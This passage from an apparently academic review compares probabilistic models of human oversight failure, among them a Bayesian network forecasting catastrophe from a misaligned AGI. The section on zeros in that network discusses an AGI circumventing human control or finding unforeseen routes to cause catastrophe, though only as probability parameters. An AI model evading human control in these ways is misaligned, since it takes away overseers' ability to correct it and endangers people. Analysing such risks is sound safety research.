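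### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Wen represents uncertain inputs with a credal network, a Bayesian network in which probabilities can be ranges. A full calculation finds the lowest and highest results that values within those ranges can produce. The modeller doesn't have to decide which values are most likely or whether errors in different inputs are related.

Wen ran the network only twice, once with every input at its lower limit and once with every input at its upper limit. These runs give the true range if raising any input can only raise the result. That is plausible for accidents, but not for incidents, in which the manual shutdown works at the last moment. Incidents become rarer between the two runs, from 0.29% to 0.12%. Yet an incident requires the control system to fail first, so more failures of that system should make incidents more common. Raising some inputs must therefore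 make incidents more common while raising others makes them rarer, so the highest and lowest results come from mixtures of upper and lower limits that neither run covers.

The invented reviewer shows how large the error can be. Suppose the experts' ranges from the sensitivity analysis are firm limits. The table compares the two-run method with a search over all combinations:

| Quantity | All inputs low | All inputs high | True range |
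|---|---|---|---|
| Overall miss rate | 14.5% | 48.3% | 14.5–48.3% |
| Evidence inadequate, given a miss | 45% | 32% | 25–62% |

Two runs are enough for the miss rate because a stronger cause can only add misses. An investigator who wants to know what caused a miss needs more runs. Inadequate evidence is the most probable explanation when its own link is at its upper limit and all other inputs are at their lower limits.

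Even a correct credal range is hard to act on if it is wide. A company that would add an automatic check if the miss rate exceeded 35% can't decide from a range that extends both above and below 35%. With a probability distribution, the company could see which side is more likely, but the distribution would require assumptions that the credal network avoids.

### Causes that the zeros exclude

A zero in a conditional probability table has the same effect as leaving out the leak. The final table in Pilditch's network has 32 rows, and 30 of them set the probability of catastrophe to zero. Many of these zeros are true by definition, since an AGI that nobody has built cannot cause a catastrophe.

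Other entries in the table are assumptions. One sets the probability of catastrophe at zero if a powerful, misaligned AGI cannot circumvent human control. But people who could stop the AGI may still fail to, which would be a miss. Replacing that zero with 10% would raise the forecast from 1.58% to 1.72%.

Another zero probability in the network affects the forecast more because it applies in 80% of cases. In those cases, the system around the AGI offers no means of causing a catastrophe, and the network treats the AGI as powerless. If the AGI found an unforeseen route in 5% of them, the forecast would be 1.89%.

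Srivastava and Sah assume that harm occurs only when the AI system fails, which leaves out the harm reviewers cause by reversing sound decisions. Gaube and colleagues say that effective oversight should also reduce the risks introduced by human intervention. If the lender's reviewers wrongly reversed 1% of the AI's 970 sound decisions, they would add about 10 bad decisions a month to the 4.5 failures they miss. Human review would then reduce the number of bad decisions by 44%, compared with 82% without counting these mistakes.

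One of Wen's tables, based on expert judgement, gives the probability of an error due to noise and heat. It is 2.1% with noise alone, 10% with heat alone and zero with neither, so this part of the network has no leak. With both, the probability is 100%, which taken literally means that every operator in a hot and noisy room makes an error. A noisy-OR would give 12% for the same combination.

The ship models don't need a separate leak parameter if experts fill in complete tables, because the experts can assign a probability above zero to the row in which every condition is favourable. CREAM also has a minimum error probability above zero for each level of control, so an operator can make errors even under good conditions.

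### The models compared

None of the models in the table separates inadequate evidence, workload and over-trust as reasons why someone supervising a modern AI agent might miss a problem.

| Model | What counts as failure | How the person appears | Source of the numbers | Treated as independent | Unlisted causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilditch | Existential catastrophe from a misaligned AGI | Implementers who may be blind to their system or unable to understand the AGI | Earlier forecasts and the modeller's own estimates | Five root nodes, including blindness and opacity | Excluded by zeros |
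| Srivastava and Sah | Failure of an AI system that leads to harm | One automation level for all human control | Invented examples and one real event | Failure probability and automation level | No harm without an AI failure |
| Wen | Accident in a process plant | Operator who answers alarms and can shut the process down | Reliability handbooks, IDHEAS data and expert judgement | All four safeguards in the layer analysis | Excluded in the table for noise and heat |
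| Zhang and colleagues | Operator error in a ship emergency | Perception, decision and execution | Expert judgement | Root nodes of the network | Possible within the experts' tables |
| Sezer and colleagues | Operator error in remote ship control | CREAM's levels of control | Expert judgement | Root nodes of the network | Minimum error rate at each level of control |
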